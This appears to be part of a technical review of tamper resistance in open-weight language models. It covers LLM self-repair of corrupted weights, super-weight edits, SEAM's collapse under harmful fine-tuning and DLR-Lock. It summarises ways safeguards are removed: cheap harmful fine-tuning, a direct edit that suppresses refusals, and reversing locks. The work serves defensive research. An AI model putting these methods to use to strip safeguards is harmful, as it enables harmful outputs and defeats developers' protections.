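Fan, He and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt at repair in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They overwrote eight rows of one down projection in Qwen3.5-27B with very large random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, while the intact model solved 58.5%. They then gave an intact Qwen3.5-27B access to the damaged weights and told it only that some values were corrupt. It could run code and test the damaged copy up to 20 times, but could not train the copy or read the original weights.

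The model first edited the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. In one matrix the largest was 1,397 times the median, while no other exceeded 162 times. The model capped all weights above 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%, close to the original model's. The caps on the other 19 matrices may have reduced outliers that the copy needed.

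The repair also worked on tasks that weren't used to find it. On six tests involving images, the average score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the intact model's.

An intact copy of the same model made this repair, although Fan and colleagues compare it to a broken robot that fixes itself. The intact copy worked without referring to the original weights, so another model of similar ability might have managed the repair too. Smaller models from the same family, with 2 billion to 9 billion weights, all failed to repair damaged copies of themselves.

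This damage was easier to repair because the random numbers went up to 10.1, while the largest original weight in the eight rows was 0.071. After the repair, the rows still held random numbers, but none above 0.108. The model could evidently work almost normally without the original weights in those rows once the noise was small enough. By contrast, a zeroed super weight doesn't stand out by its size, because millions of other weights are close to zero, and capping large values can't restore it. The method would therefore work much better against a bit flip that makes a weight enormous than against an edit that removes one. It would also be less useful against AdvParams and NNSplitter, which keep the altered weights within the normal range.

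*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) measures how far repaired weights are from the originals in five smaller models. A score of 0 means they match the originals, and 1 means they are as far away as the damaged weights were. A direct mathematical correction of the matrices scored between 0.06 and 0.39. LoRA fine-tuning scored between 1.01 and 1.40, so it left the weights further from the originals than the damage had, although it can still improve performance on a task. The OLMo-1B repair had a similar result.

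Such training can have side effects. Pythia, one of the five models, had a perplexity of 194 before the damage and 202 after a direct repair, but 343 when the researchers added LoRA to that repair. Someone who retrained a disabled model might get it working again but leave it worse at other things.

None of these studies tests whether a zeroed super weight can be repaired using only the damaged model and ordinary text. This is the most important test for this question, and the OLMo-1B experiment suggests that it would take little compute.

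### Whether ordinary fine-tuning removes the sensitivity

Customers often fine-tune their copies, so an owner would need to know whether an edit would still work afterwards. It probably would, since further training did not move the super weights in the two chat models Yu and colleagues examined or the critical experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Subramanian and colleagues report a more precise figure. After LoRA training, the average size of OLMo-1B's super weights differed by only 0.03%, and they were still about 58 times larger than their neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LoRA trained only the attention matrices in this experiment, and the super weights are in other matrices. The researchers also argue that LoRA would affect very large weights least in proportion to their size, which is plausible. If training changes two weights by the same amount and one is 58 times larger,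 its relative change is 58 times smaller.

Someone can deliberately remove the sensitivity by switching off critical weights at random during training, as Oh and colleagues did. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train the model to rely less on those weights, because it reduces the model's error, and an intact super weight helps keep that error low.

A lock is different because it raises the error, so training tends to work against it. That may be why fine-tuning undid much of the effect of the small locks on image classifiers. The same reasoning applies once the owner has zeroed a super weight, since training would then favor any change that compensated for the missing weight. The Self-Destruct trapdoor avoided this problem only because its invalid gradients stopped all fine-tuning.

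### A model that collapses under harmful training

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes a model lose its abilities when someone trains it to give harmful answers. The developer prepares the model before release so that harmful and harmless examples produce opposing gradients. If h is the gradient from harmful examples and b the gradient from harmless ones, a small training step of size s on harmful examples has this effect:

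change in error on harmless examples ≈ −s · (h · b)

Each step towards harmful answers lowers the model's error on everything else if the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive product), and raises it if they point in opposite directions (a negative product). SEAM also raises the model's error on harmful examples in advance, so an attacker needs more steps, which do more damage.

The preparation takes 500 training steps and is not limited to a few weights. It lowered Llama-2-7B's average on four standard tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

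The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 harmful examples at several strengths. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The harmfulness score comes from a program that rates the models' answers to harmful requests. Ability is the average score on the four tests.

| Model and harmful training | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
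| Llama-2-7B, none | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, mild | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, strong | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, worst case | 77.4 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worst case | 78.0 | 12.6 | 61.3 | 35.5 |

After strong training, Llama-2-7B wrote strings of common words and punctuation. The results for the two newer models are less impressive than the paper suggests. Both of the worst cases meet its definition of a successful attack, which is harmfulness above 10% while ability stays above 30%. Preparing Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its ability by about six points before any attack.

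The paper includes a rare test of whether someone can repair a collapsed language model using only the collapsed copy. The researchers trained a collapsed Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, trying harmless examples, harmful ones and an equal mixture. The model's average score was 24.5% after the collapse, and the training never raised it above 25.8%. According to the paper, the repair attempt took 50 times as much effort as the attack, though the settings it lists imply about 500 times as many training examples.

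This is good evidence that a language model can be hard to repair, but weak evidence about a model with one missing weight. SEAM's collapse came from training that could change every weight, so the model may have lost much more of what it had learned. The researchers also tried only one training recipe, and they did not test whether learning from an intact model, which worked for OLMo-1B, would have worked here.

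SEAM's protection depends on gradients, so it does not stop someone who edits the weights directly. A known edit that suppresses refusals without any training succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts with SEAM and 99% without it. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the edit's success rate to 36%.

SEAM isn't an off-switch either. The owner can't trigger it, and someone who uses a stolen model without retraining it will never set it off.

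### Making all fine-tuning more expensive

DLR-Lock, from Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, lets anyone run a model but makes it costlier to train. The researchers, who work at Apple, replace each feed-forward part with a stack of thin layers that has about the same number of weights in total. In their main tests, each stack has 140 to 150 layers:

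next x = x + a · U · g(V · norm(x))

The matrix V reduces the number of entries in the vector, to only 32 in the smallest model, and U restores the original number. g is a simple nonlinear function, norm rescales the vector, and a is a learned number.

A computer running the model can discard each layer's result as soon as the next layer has used it. Training works backwards through the layers to calculate gradients, so it has to keep those results or recompute them. Splitting one feed-forward part into 140 thin layers therefore adds far more work to training than to normal use.

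Sakamoto and colleagues trained each stack to imitate the part it replaced, then trained all the stacks together, with the rest of the model fixed, so that the model's predictions matched the original's. Qwen3-0.6B lost some quality, with its perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.5 to 23.4 and its MMLU score falling from 40.3% to 36.8%. With the deepest stacks, Qwen3-8B took 2.35 times as long to read a 1,024-token prompt and 1.22 times as long to read a 32,768-token one. Shallower stacks caused almost no delay but should offer less protection.

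When the researchers fine-tuned both versions of Qwen3-0.6B, the ordinary model needed 4.8 times fewer tokens to match the locked model's best result. Recomputing intermediate results added another third to the cost for the locked model:

4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

The locked model never matched the ordinary model's best result, so 6.4 is a minimum. Measured processor time differed by a factor of 109, but much of that gap came from software that nobody had optimised for the new design.

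LoRA doesn't avoid the extra computation, because training still has to work back through every thin layer. The more serious threat is that someone could reverse the replacement, turning the stacks back into ordinary feed-forward parts. The researchers found that this takes about as much computation as locking the model. One organisation could do this and share the unlocked weights with everyone else. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an efficient reversal needs data similar to the developer's own training data, but the web text they used for locking is publicly available.

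DLR-Lock also increases the computing resources needed for legitimate fine-tuning. It could in principle do the same for retraining a disabled model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from restoring the edited weight's original value. It might also remove the weakness that a tiny edit relies on, because it replaces the down projections that contain the super weights. Nobody seems to have checked whether the new stacks have super weights too.

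### Why safeguards in open-weight models rarely last

Both designs respond to the problem that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can do this to any model, and that developers can only make it difficult. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

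Bringing a model back often takes very little training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* reports that in 2023 researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Even if a defence like DLR-Lock made such training 6.4 times as expensive, it would cost less than $1.30.

Researchers disagree about what would make a safeguard last. Casper and colleagues see promise in removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. One group did this for dangerous biology using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than filtering out toxic language, but results vary. Another group found that its filter did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also unclear how to filter subjects such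 as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the biology result. They fine-tuned two of that group's 6.9-billion-weight models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, on questions about dangerous biology. After the same amount of fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%. This apparent benefit of filtering disappeared when the researchers rewrote the filtered model's attention weights in a mathematically equivalent form before fine-tuning. The change left the model's outputs the same but altered how it learned, and it then reached 69.3%.

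They could also use the same method to make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The paper concludes that the apparent resistance was an artefact of how the developers had written the weights. The results on new questions are less clear-cut. The filtered model scored 45.3% before the rewriting and 54.0% after it, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The rewriting closed more than half of the gap, but each result is an average of only three runs.

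Rosati and colleagues also construct a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a task but can learn it in one training step. Removing information therefore can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, though filtering may still help in practice.

Sakamoto and colleagues are sceptical of a different approach, which trains a model to resist further training. The defender has to find suitable weights with the same optimisation methods that an attacker will use to escape from them. In a test on a very small network, none of their training runs found weights that both kept the network's behaviour and had the properties they used as signs of resistance. Rescaling the layers does produce such weights, but an attacker can detect and reverse it.

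Zeroing a super weight protects less against retraining than data filtering does, because it leaves almost all of the model's knowledge in place, whereas filtering tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights altogether. Even researchers who trust filtering would have little reason to expect a one-weight edit to resist determined retraining.
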